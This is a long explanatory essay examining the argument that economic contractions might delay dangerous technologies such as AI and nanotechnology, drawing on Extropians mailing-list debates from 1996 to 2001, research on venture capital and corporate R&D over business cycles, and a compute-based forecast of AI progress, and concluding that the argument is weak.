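# Slowing the economy to delay dangerous technology: the argument and the case against it

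## The proposal and where it came from

An economic contraction is a fall in an economy's total output over months or years, as in a recession or a depression. People lose jobs, firms close, and governments usually try to end it. Some people who worry about technology that could kill everyone have asked whether a contraction might delay it, so that people could use the extra years to prepare. New technology often comes from young companies that will probably fail, and they depend on money that investors can afford to lose. When there is less of that money, fewer of these companies start.

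The danger is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even a bad worldwide recession does not normally count, because people recover from it. Slowing the economy would therefore mean accepting a recoverable harm to lower the chance of a permanent one.

In full, the argument is a chain of four links:

1. A contraction means fewer risky firms and less research.
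2. With fewer such firms and less research, dangerous technology arrives later.
3. A later arrival leaves room for more preparation.
4. More preparation lowers the risk.

The money at the start of the chain is mostly venture capital, which investors put into young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership. For AI, "preparation" mainly means safety work, which is research meant to make advanced AI act as intended. Texts from 2001 to 2013 call this Friendly AI work. For a weapon or a runaway organism, preparation could mean defences or treaties.

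A chain of argument like this is weaker than it first seems. Someone who gave each link a 70% chance of holding, provided the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 24% chance. The 70% is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a link has the opposite effect. If a slump cut safety work more than everything else, the delay could leave the world less prepared than before.

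A contraction is temporary, whereas slower trend growth is a lasting cut in the yearly growth rate and has a much larger effect over decades. An economy that shrinks by 3% in a bad year and then catches up ends the decade about where it would have been anyway. If growth drops from 3% a year to 2% and stays there, the economy after thirty years is about a quarter smaller than it would have been. An argument that works for one may not work for the other.

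Both would be forms of indirect blocking, which hinders a technology by weakening the conditions it needs, such as money, without restricting the technology itself. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed a direct approach, relinquishment, in which people identify the research they judge too dangerous and give it up. Indirect blocking is not selective, so bakeries would lose credit along with laboratories.

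Welcoming a downturn is also different from causing one. A person can believe that some past recession gave humanity a little more time and still think it wrong, or hopeless, to bring on the next. The claim that someone should try to slow growth needs more support than the claim that slower growth would lower the risk. It requires somebody able to do it, and a reason to think that the harm from poverty and disorder along the way would not outweigh the benefit of the delay.

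### A market crash in 1996

Parts of the argument appear, surprisingly, in the archives of the Extropians mailing list. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) described a group centred in California that wanted to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Many on the list looked forward to the Singularity, which Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) tied to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge compared the scale of this change to the rise of human life on Earth. When list members discussed the connection between economic slumps and delays in technology, they treated it as bad news.

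At the end of September 1996, a list member named Chris Hind wrote that the Singularity was right around the corner and that nobody could stop it. He asked whether a hitman sent after Eric Drexler could, since Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* had popularised nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom. Anders Sandberg (1996), in *Re: Stopping the Singularity*, replied on 2 October that Drexler's death might even speed things up by drawing media attention. Sandberg, whom Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) places among the list's most influential members, had what he called a more realistic scenario, named "House of Cards", which came from a scenario-planning exercise.

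Some accident, perhaps an earthquake in Tokyo, causes stock markets to crash around the world. A few large banks and insurers fail, and because insurers insure one another, the failures spread. Savers find their money frozen or gone, and companies lay people off. A depression approaches faster than anyone had planned for, and the belief that nothing can stop it helps to bring it on. Poor countries lose their foreign capital and their export markets for coffee and cacao at the same time. In rich countries, the newly unemployed get little welfare because governments are busy saving the remaining banks and the currency. People lose faith in official money and band together for protection. This frightens the state, which spends its last resources on policing them.

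When Sandberg's group played this through, they ended with a world of more or less independent farming communities, many under neo-feudal rule. Advanced research had become practically impossible, because genetic engineering needs purified enzymes and an internet needs electricity. Sandberg concluded that the Singularity might still come later but that the crash would "delay it considerably".

He offered this as a scenario, not as a plan. Hind was horrified and asked how likely it was. Sandberg (1996) replied on 6 October that he did not know. One participant in the exercise had thought it the most realistic of the scenarios, while the economist there had found it less likely than the others. Sandberg noted that there were brakes, such as the deliberate delays in stock-trading systems, and that governments did sometimes act sensibly, a view he joked was almost heretical on that list. But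 he wanted the others to admit how many of their grand visions assumed continued economic growth.

The story supports the four-link chain less well than it first appears to. It does connect an economic event to a later arrival of powerful technology, but only through the loss of electricity and long-range trade, and a recession that merely makes investors nervous causes neither. The story also leaves no room for preparation. In Sandberg's telling, Drexler and the members of the list, who might have spent the extra years thinking about the dangers, are building generators or tending the sick if they are lucky. Their descendants would meet the same technology later, possibly knowing less about it.

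### Joy's essay and the argument over control

The fear behind the proposed delay reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying device can become many. The best-known scenario, which Joy took from Drexler, was "gray goo": tiny artificial replicators that outcompete natural life and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy also expected machines to reach roughly human-level computing power by about 2030, and doubted that people who could barely make reliable software would handle the result well.

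Joy did not think that building defences would solve the problem. Drexler had proposed an active shield, which would work like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought it could attack the biosphere itself. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Readers were unsure how much he wanted to forbid. According to a report of a talk he gave later that year, which Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, passed on to its followers, some people misread him as wanting a ban. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, accepted that the problem was real but objected to his tunnel vision. They argued that societies shape technologies as they spread, and that forecasts that leave this out make the future look unavoidable.

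Joy's essay supplied a premise for weakening the economy, though he did not propose doing so. He wrote that governments had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but that companies were developing the new technologies "almost exclusively", and for profit. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade and to draw investment into every branch of nanotechnology. If profit drives this work, a collapse in profits should slow it. But the same essay gives a reason to doubt that a shortage of capital would be much of a barrier. Joy most feared that small groups would be able to do the damage with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials, and such work needs little capital.

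The Extropians argued about control that October, in a thread called "Let's hear Eugene's ideas". Eugene Leitl, who wrote from the University of Munich, had been warning the list about AI. His warnings confused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which wanted to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one. As far as Yudkowsky could tell, Leitl expected disaster from self-improving AI, nanotechnology and possibly even uploading (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). James Rogers, another member, guessed that the real worry was negligence, because researchers thought hard about building a self-improving AI but hardly at all about releasing it. He would have limited its computing resources until other safeguards existed.

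In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000), Brian Atkins, a director of the Institute, wanted something more realistic. He wrote that within twenty years at most, hackers and scientists everywhere would be making AIs, and there would probably be no "Turing Police" to hunt them down. Hal Finney disagreed. He thought superhuman AI could easily take longer than twenty years, because nanotechnology might be late, chips might stop improving, software might go on improving slowly, and AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He did not list a recession as a reason. He also expected public alarm to grow after Joy's "trumpet blast", and progress to come gradually enough for society to notice and perhaps restrict the research. Atkins replied the same night that no government would outlaw a kind of software once it had become a huge market, and asked who would read every line of code that every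 hacker typed.

If large profits protect a technology from the law, as that remark about the market suggests, someone who despairs of the law might consider reducing the profits instead. Nobody in the exchange drew that conclusion. Leitl (2000), replying on 3 October, offered no complete solution. He argued that human curiosity evolved when a rash experiment killed a few individuals but the group still gained, whereas a few specific technologies now let one small decision do damage on a vast scale. He wanted to use the established methods for managing high-risk projects, along with some enforcement against people who would not comply, though he expected that enforcement to be oppressive and nasty. He thought it would soon do more harm than good and did not want to take it past that point, but it could still reduce the number of places where a catastrophe might begin. He wanted no regulation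 of AI as it stood in 2000, because he thought the field was "already ailing" and nowhere near the threshold of danger.

The list's most persistent advocate of caution wanted narrow restraint at a critical time and regretted that the field was doing badly, which is very different from hoping for a slump.

A harder objection to delay of any kind came up in January 2001. John Marlow, another member, favoured nanotechnology but opposed building anything smarter than people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Active shields*, answered that the order of arrival mattered. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then survive superhuman intelligence as well, whereas a friendly AI that came first could help with nanotechnology. Two days later Yudkowsky added that stopping progress would not be enough. He claimed that the world's networked computers could already support an AI, so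 people would have to move the whole world backwards and keep it there for ever, or some later generation would face the same problem. Marlow asked whether AI was not a matter of quality rather than quantity, and he was surely right to question the claim about the computers of 2001. But even if those computers could not support an AI, stopping progress would still leave the problem to a later generation unless the halt lasted for ever. A recession can at best postpone a dangerous technology, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

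### The bust, and "Keeping AI at bay"

By then the boom in internet companies was over. While it lasted, the Foresight Institute's news page had run a headline about whether the "New Economy" might be an early sign of the coming Singularity. The contraction that followed was mild for the economy as a whole but far worse for young technology companies. US output after inflation fell by about half a percent between the end of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001, and it had passed its old peak by early 2002, according to quarterly figures on a San José State University page.

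Webmind, one of the companies that failed, was trying to build exactly what Leitl feared. Goertzel (2001) told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after it closed on 2 April. He and five co-founders had set out in early 1998 to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent program. They had enough money for a few months and planned to live off stock-market predictions in the meantime. They still attracted investors. One early backer pitched Webmind to others as the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see, since even a failure would give them something to talk about. By April 2001, Goertzel wrote, anyone proposing such a company to a serious businessperson would be laughed out of the conversation.

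This case illustrates the first link of the chain, but it also shows how little may follow from it. The project survived the company's collapse. Goertzel told the list on 30 April that he hoped to release an improved version of the software later that year for others to build on, and he put real AI one to three years away, given a team of fifteen to thirty. That forecast was far too optimistic, so the loss of Webmind probably delayed dangerous AI by very little. Meanwhile, Techdirt's *New Approach, Old Economy* (2001), summarising a *New York Times* article from that April, reported that lots of people were still starting companies, though as cheaply as they could, and that investors still had billion-dollar funds to invest.

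Two days after Webmind closed, Daniel Ust (2001) posted a long message on central banking to the Extropians list, *Re: ECON: The Fed's Y2K Recession of 2001*. He ended it by saying that transhumanists should care because developing and enjoying technology takes a sustainably growing economy. The argument for slowing the economy to delay technology relies on the same premise, but Ust wanted the technology, so he regretted the downturn.

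The argument about slowing down came to a head later that month, in a thread that began on 27 April when Jerry Mitchell asked how he might help to bring about a singularity. Leonardo Gonzalez (2001), in *RE: How to help create a singularity*, recommended Java as a first programming language. Leitl (2001), answering Mitchell the next day, suggested a career in research, preferably in neuroscience or nanotechnology. But he had lost patience with AI, and the thread soon had a new title, "Keeping AI at bay". Leitl compared people who wanted to build an AI to parents who let their children play soccer on a minefield. He wrote that he did not need to be certain of catastrophe, because a non-negligible chance was enough. He said that Joy was right, and that one could forget the word relinquishment and "just hold the horses until we're ready."

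In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 30 April that nobody could eliminate existential risk, so the aim had to be to minimize the total, and that refusing to accept any risk could lead people to choose a larger one. Leitl had asked whether holding back was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down lowers risk in at least as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raises risk.

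That demand was fair, and it also applies to anyone who hopes for a contraction. Leitl came closest to an answer when the writer Damien Broderick asked him what being "ready" would mean. He replied on 1 May that it meant reducing humanity's vulnerability through uploading. He thought AI was probably easier than uploading and might arrive abruptly, because hardware was improving faster than the software that ran on it. Sandberg questioned the abruptness within hours. Leitl expected uploading to take a long time because nobody knew how to translate a brain into an efficient program. Given enough time, people could gradually turn into something as capable as the machines, and the threat would fade. He still worried that the first people to convert might not wait for the rest.

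This gives a reason why time would help, but the reason supports delaying AI *relative to* research on the brain, and an economic contraction would not selectively slow AI. If a slump slowed both by three years, uploading would trail AI by as much as before. Friendly AI work, the preparation Yudkowsky prefers, has the same problem to the extent that it depends on the same donors and economy.

Leitl came closest to discussing the mechanism itself on 2 May, in a side dispute about why computer scientists avoided unusual approaches. "Of course it's the economy", he wrote. Researchers had to publish to win grants, and firms had to ship products before their competitors did, so both avoided risks, he argued. Industry no longer seemed able to afford open-ended research, and considerable investment was hard to justify when the return might be decades away. He was complaining about ordinary commercial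 pressure more than that year's recession, and the only hope he saw was in clever patrons. By 4 May, he and Damien Sullivan were discussing evolutionary algorithms and chess.

By the spring of 2001, every part of the argument had appeared on the list. Sandberg had linked a crash to a long delay, Joy had tied the dangerous technologies to profit, Leitl had asked for time, and a slump had closed the AI company Webmind. None of these texts combines those points into the claim that a contraction would make the world safer by keeping risky companies from starting.

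Most of those who wrote to the list later that year wanted to speed up or protect the technology rather than delay it. In August Randy Smith complained that investors now chased rising share prices instead of finished products, and that the free market might therefore need two hundred years to deliver AI and nanotechnology. Robert Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Ageing recession warning*, thought that understanding the problem well enough could cut two hundred years to twenty. After the attacks of 11 September, J. R. Molloy (2001), in *Protecting The Singularity*, wanted to guard the Singularity's hardware, and "the financial world that supports it", from terrorists.

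Drexler went further and called for faster development. As KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology* (2001) reported in December, he told members of the Foresight Institute that the longer the world waited, the smaller, cheaper and easier to hide a nanotechnology project could be. He also told them that a nanotechnology boom was beginning and that private investment in the field already exceeded the government's. After the dot-com collapse, some investors who had lost interest in internet companies turned to nanotechnology, the technology behind the gray goo scenario. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* describes venture capitalists putting billions into the field in those years.

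## What downturns do to new firms and research

The slump of 2001 closed Webmind, yet by the end of that year investors were taking an interest in nanotechnology. These two cases conflict, so the first step in the argument needs broader evidence. Economists have gathered a good deal of it from start-ups, patents and research budgets over several decades. In a recession, many new companies fail to raise their first funding, and the most inventive ones suffer most. But large companies have long done most industrial research, and a recession rarely forces them to stop.

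### How a contraction reaches a young company

Venture capital firms mostly invest other people's money. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions commit money to a ten-year fund. The fund's managers buy stakes in young companies during the first few years and later turn those stakes into cash by listing the companies on the stock market or selling them to other firms. A successful "exit" of this kind usually takes seven to ten years. In theory, these long commitments should protect start-ups from recessions, because most recessions end long before the fund does.

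Bad stock markets hurt venture funds mainly by making it harder for them to sell their stakes in companies. Companies tend to go public in waves, when share prices are high, and a company that cannot go public has less bargaining power with a buyer. In the first quarter of 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, venture funds paid out more than $20 billion to their investors and managers, up from less than $4 billion two quarters earlier. When such payments stop, the institutions that invest in venture funds have less to put into the next one. Their publicly traded shares have usually lost value too, and they respond by cutting the amount they set aside for venture capital.

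Fund managers expect money to become scarce in a downturn. According to *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), they hold back cash for the companies they already own, which are losing other sources of money, so new companies have to wait. Even an investor with plenty of cash may turn down a good start-up, because it will need several rounds of funding and the first is wasted if nobody pays for the second. Investors worry about this most when a company is years away from earning anything.

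The shortage also spreads to companies that had nothing to do with the original trouble. After the dot-com collapse, funds heavily invested in information technology became more likely to drop their other companies, including biotechnology firms. A slump that begins in one industry could therefore somewhat slow a technology in another.

Start-ups also lose customers in a recession, but Howell and colleagues found less evidence that this explains the fall in investment. If lost sales were the main cause, investors should cut back more on consumer goods than on biotechnology, where products may be years from sale. In past recessions, neither field's share of venture deals changed much.

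Several things can reduce the harm downturns do to new firms and research. Skilled people who lose their jobs are easier to hire, and some of them start companies. Governments may step in, as Canada, France, Germany and the UK did in 2020. *Venture capital-backed innovation and recessions*, by Howell, Lerner and colleagues, reports that they committed billions to venture firms and the companies those firms fund. Booms also waste some of the talent they attract. Bai (2025) found that extra venture money in an area leads start-ups there to hire more, but that the jobs do not last as long. People who take them are more likely to have left venture-backed companies altogether within two years, and the scientists and engineers among them are promoted more slowly. A bust may therefore destroy less lasting technical work than the drop in hiring suggests.

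An economic contraction is also different from a venture capital bust. The severe venture bust of 2001 came with only a mild recession. Individual sectors can also have brief venture booms, as clean energy did from 2004 to 2006 and cryptocurrencies did from 2016 to 2018. Someone who wanted to reduce funding for risky companies would focus mostly on the venture market, and shrinking the whole economy is a crude way to affect it.

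### Which start-ups go missing

Howell and colleagues matched venture capital deals to 2.68 million patents that American firms obtained between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, measured from the economy's peak to its next trough, the number of early-stage deals dropped by about 30% and the money in them by 39%. The number of late-stage deals hardly changed. The money in them may have fallen too, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. When the Covid-19 recession began, investors made 34% fewer early-stage deals a week in the four months after 4 March 2020 than in the previous five months, while late-stage investment held up much better.

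Venture-backed companies produced only 3.6% of all patents, but theirs were unusually good, with 2.9% ranking among the 1% that other inventors cited most. In recessions their share of all patents fell by 5.6%, which is a drop from 3.6% to only about 3.4%.

The fall in quality is more striking. In normal times, a patent from an early-stage company is about two percentage points more likely than an ordinary patent to reach that top 1%. In recessions, the advantage shrinks to one point, and early-stage companies' patents draw on a narrower range of fields and have weaker links to academic science. Late-stage companies show no such decline.

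The decline disappeared when Howell and colleagues compared each company's patents in good times with its own patents in bad times, which suggests that existing companies did not become less innovative. They concluded that investors were choosing less innovative companies, though firms that first patent in a recession may be less innovative for some other reason. Early-stage companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession largely escaped the fall in quality, which also suggests that the supply of money matters. In a later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), Howell, Lerner and colleagues traced the pattern to start-up hubs, where investors in downturns turn to firms that are less innovative but closer to making a profit.

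This is the best support for the first link in the argument. In most fields, a recession keeps novel, science-based companies from getting started.

Comparing start-ups from busy and quiet periods in the venture market gives some idea of what those missing companies might have become. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tracked 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004 through the end of 2010.

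| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years (companies that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies first funded when venture investment was high failed more often, but their successes were bigger and more inventive. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf took this to mean that investors with plenty of money make riskier bets. Foolish bets alone would have produced more failures without the bigger successes.

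A quiet quarter produces 118 fewer new companies than a busy one, including about 51 fewer that eventually fail and about 9 fewer that go public. Fewer than one in ten of the missing companies would therefore have reached the stock market. But a company that built a dangerous technology would be an extreme case, and busy quarters tend to produce extreme cases. On this evidence, a shortage of money should remove potentially dangerous start-ups at a somewhat higher rate than ordinary ones.

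One objection is that exciting inventions may attract the money, in which case the busy quarters were more inventive for reasons unrelated to funding. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tried to separate the two explanations by looking at money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But the same institutions invest in both buyout and venture funds, and they tend to put more into both at the same time. The results held up, and the estimated effects became larger. The link between busy quarters and failure shrank by more than half when they left out 1998 to 2000, so the internet bubble accounts for much of it. They also defined quiet quarters by the number of start-ups receiving money, so a quiet quarter is not the same as a recession.

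Venture capital reaches fewer than one in two hundred new American firms. *The Growth Potential of Startups over the Business Cycle* (Sedláček and Sterk, 2014) covers new firms more broadly, using records of 98% of private employment in the United States from 1979 to 2011 to follow the firms founded in each year as a group. There were 30% fewer new firms in 2009 than in 2006. Firms started in bad years also tended to stay small after the economy recovered. The number of jobs a group created in its first year was strongly correlated with its size five years later (0.68). Differences in size between groups came more from the average size of their firms than from the number of firms.

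In Sedláček and Sterk's model, firms founded in bad years stay smaller because of the kinds of business people start then. The data end in 2011, but the model predicted that firms founded in 2008 would be 13% smaller at age five than those founded in 2006, because fewer of them had the potential to grow large, and almost 20% smaller by age twenty. The 2014 version of the paper attributed at least 90% of the variation between groups of firms of the same age to conditions in the year they were founded. In the final version (Sedláček and Sterk 2017), this became the looser "the majority".

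A short contraction can therefore have a lasting effect on the firms that begin during it, which supports the argument for slowing the economy. It is less clear how much this applies to dangerous technology, because most of the firms in those records have nothing to do with advanced research, and a firm's number of employees is a poor measure of how dangerous its work is. Goertzel, for example, expected to finish his AI with a small team.

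### Research inside large companies

The first link is less secure because start-ups do not do most research. Between 1957 and 1998, companies with at least 5,000 employees carried out 81% of the research and development that American industry both paid for and performed, according to National Science Foundation figures in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (Barlevy, 2005).

Barlevy found that research is procyclical, meaning it rises and falls with the economy. From 1954 to 2002, research spending, the number of scientists and engineers in industry, or both fell in almost every recession year, except in the early 1980s. In theory, though, a recession is a good time for a large company to do research, because sales are weak and it loses little by moving people from production to the laboratory. The results may then be ready when customers return. This is a modern version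 of an idea associated with Joseph Schumpeter, who thought downturns helped productivity grow. Companies do seem to retrain staff and replace equipment in slack periods.

One explanation, from Philippe Aghion and co-authors, is that companies would like to do more research in a slump but cannot borrow the money. Barlevy tested this on listed companies with at least $50 million in cash or a net worth of at least $150 million, roughly the top third on each measure. These companies should have had the least trouble paying for research, but their research spending dipped even more clearly in recessions, and it dipped in the early 1980s as well.

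Aghion and co-authors later studied French firms and found that those with good access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad years, while those that struggled to borrow devoted a smaller share. This is easier to reconcile with the earlier result than it seems, because the earlier result concerns the amount of research rather than its share of investment. A company that cuts research by 5% and new buildings by 20% spends less on research but gives it a larger share.

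Barlevy's own explanation is imitation. Once a company patents or sells something new, rivals can learn from it and start to take away the profits. The inventor earns most in the first few years and wants them to fall in a boom. It could do the research in the slump and keep the results secret until the economy recovered, but inventors tend to file for patents soon after a discovery. Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, argued that companies therefore concentrate too much of their research in booms, which makes the economy as a whole worse off.

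A contraction reduces research not only by making credit scarce, but because even rich companies cut back when they expect weak sales. Research spending also swings more in industries whose products go out of date quickly, and much of the computer business seems to fit that description. This favors someone who wants to slow research, but a rich company can choose to keep spending if it expects a technology to pay off even in a weak economy, or fears that a rival will get there first. The large companies behind much of the AI investment since 2022 might well do so.

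### The 1930s

Research continued through the Great Depression, which was far deeper than any recession in the studies above. In Sandberg's 1996 scenario, by contrast, a depression makes advanced research practically impossible.

Individual inventors did suffer. *Crisis Innovation*, by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, compared changes in patenting across parts of the United States that were in different degrees of financial distress. It found that local distress caused a sudden and lasting drop in patents from technological entrepreneurs, in every major class of technology. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020), calls them "independent inventors". Patenting had followed similar trends in the different places before the crisis, which is a good reason to think that the distress caused the drop. These inventors were the largest source of innovation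 at the time.

This was the 1930s equivalent of the missing start-ups. Even so, Babina and colleagues concluded that innovation can be more resilient in a crisis than it first appears.

The economic historian Alexander Field argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. American businesses produced far more in 1941 than in 1929 with hardly any more labour or capital, so they must have found much better ways of using what they had. Rearmament had begun to raise output by 1941, which may make the decade look a little better than it was, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gain.

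Both findings can be true because Babina and colleagues counted new patents from one group of inventors, while Field measured how productively the whole economy used its knowledge, including inventions from the 1920s that took years to spread. Inventors who could no longer pay for a workshop could also look for jobs in company laboratories, which were expanding in the 1930s.

The Depression also did not stop chemists in Berlin from splitting the uranium atom at the end of 1938, the most dangerous discovery of the decade. They used modest equipment, and the government project that later built the bomb needed no private investors. The Depression devastated independent inventors in America but had no obvious effect on the discovery or the bomb.

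### Webmind, nanotechnology and the dangerous firms

In many ways the bust of 2001 followed the usual pattern. On 12 April, ten days after Webmind closed, John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that the flow of money from Silicon Valley's investors to its entrepreneurs had "abruptly stalled, at least temporarily". Plus (2001) quoted the passage to the Extropians the same day in *Silicon Valley Reacts to Economy With a New Approach*, and said he could have told them so, because consumers had paid for the good times with debt.

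Webmind was the kind of company that investors avoid in a downturn, with a highly original product and no prospect of quick profits. Goertzel (2001) described his plan to release Webmind's software in *How to help create a singularity*. He was replying to a suggestion that an AI was too complicated for a small team to build in a year or two, and that it would be better to provide a framework many people could contribute to. A company with investors to repay would have had good reason to keep such software to itself. Webmind's failure ended the salaries, which must have slowed the work, but it may also have made the software more likely to spread.

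If Webmind had really been close to a dangerous AI, that would have been a change for the worse, because a regulator can inspect a company with an office and a payroll much more easily than it can keep track of everyone who has downloaded the software.

The slump did not cut off all of nanotechnology's funding. The federal government had just launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme whose funding began in the 2001 budget year and rose in the next. In the December letter that KurzweilAI published, Drexler told supporters to expect billions in private money soon, but he was asking for donations and so had a reason to make things sound urgent. His own organisation, the Foresight Institute, worked with much smaller sums. A supporter had offered $35,000 to match new gifts, a second donor raised the sum to $50,000, and the institute reported at the end of January that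 it had earned the full match.

A downturn can move money into a dangerous technology as well as out of one, because investors who lose confidence in one field still have to invest their remaining funds somewhere.

None of these studies measured danger, so whether a downturn removes the right firms is a matter of judgement. Investors are bad at telling which start-ups will matter. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf recount that a partner at Bessemer Ventures, a leading venture capital firm, turned down a chance to meet Google's founders. A rival firm, Sequoia Capital, invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth $4 billion. A promising company can normally survive a refusal like Bessemer's by going to another investor, but in a slump many investors refuse at once, so some companies that would have become important never start, including a few that might have become dangerous.

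But the firms that a recession removes are mostly very new, with years of work ahead of them and a high chance of failing anyway. Of the start-ups that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed, 27% had gone bankrupt by 2010, and 55% had failed if we include those that had raised no money for more than five years. A company about to build something dangerous is more likely to have already raised several rounds of funding, or to belong to a large corporation, and recessions do much less to stop companies like that. The small groups that Joy feared most might never have sought investment.

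## How long a downturn would delay dangerous AI

Even when a downturn cuts spending on AI, the delay may be much shorter than the downturn. Suppose that for two years AI companies spend 30% less than they had planned. If progress is proportional to spending, they do 1.4 years' worth of work in that time, and every later result arrives about seven months late. Spending probably has diminishing returns, though, because a company short of cash drops its least promising experiments first. If progress is proportional to the square root of spending, 70% of the spending produces about 84% of the progress, and the delay is about four months.

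If companies returned to their original plans after the downturn, that delay would remain, because they would still have to do the work they had missed. To catch up, they would have to spend more than they had planned.

| Spending in the two years after the slump | Delay left if progress is proportional to spending | Delay left if progress follows the square root |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | 7 months | 4 months |
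| 15% above plan | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 30% above plan | none | half a month |

In the last row, companies spend as much over the four years as they would have without the slump. There is still a small delay under the square-root rule because the extra money buys less progress than the missing money would have.

This example treats the plan as a constant yearly budget, and AI budgets have recently come close to doubling every year. Suppose that spending was going to double each year, but instead dropped to 30% below last year's level and stayed there for two years. Chips keep working after the year in which a company buys them, so what matters is the total stock. After two years, companies would own less than half the chips they had planned to own, and would be about fifteen months behind. If spending then doubled each year from its new, lower base, the gap would widen towards two and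 a half years. If companies went straight back to their original plan, it would shrink to less than three months within two years. (This ignores improvements in chips and the fact that old ones wear out.)

So the length of the slump matters less than what happens to spending afterwards.

### A model based on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) took a similar approach with real data in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's computing power for research also grew at a roughly constant rate over those years.

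The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, and A is the quality of the algorithms, scaled so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation gives how fast algorithms improve, which depends on E, the computing power used for experiments. The parameter β accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

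After a period of adjustment, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to the growth rate of E. Both sources of progress then depend on how fast computing power grows, so halving that growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour matters separately and OpenAI's staff keeps growing by 60% a year. In that version, halving the growth rate of computing power still cut the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%.

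In OpenAI's own spending forecast, computing power grows at close to its usual rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, the model predicts that AI systems able to do month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For systems that can do them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. OpenAI forecast only slower growth, so an actual fall in chip purchases might cause a longer delay.

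How much to trust this projection depends mostly on whether algorithms can improve without more chips. The model assumes they cannot, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research by improving their own software on existing hardware. The direct evidence for the first equation comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Whitfill and colleagues did not consider it decisive. The projected dates are probably too late. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, much faster than the trend in the model.

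The delay is also shorter for nearer milestones. In the main version, the ability to do week-long tasks is delayed by only two years, because AI systems make more of the necessary progress before the slowdown begins. If computing power has diminishing returns, the same milestone is delayed by seven years.

### Whether AI spending follows the economy

Large companies usually do less research in recessions, but AI spending since 2022 has followed investors' hopes for AI more closely than the state of the economy.

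The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% in 2023. Total venture funding shrank, and at one point in 2022 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost about 60% of its market value. OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and investors put large sums into companies building similar systems while interest rates were still rising. This is good evidence that expensive borrowing alone does not stop an AI boom, but weaker evidence about the effect of a contraction, because the American economy grew in both years.

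The sums have grown much larger since then. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending (spending on long-lasting assets, here mostly chips and data centres) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

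AI spending on this scale affects the economy as well as depending on it. According to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026), AI investment helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the most recent quarter. If AI spending and the economy fell together, the fall in spending might have helped cause the downturn.

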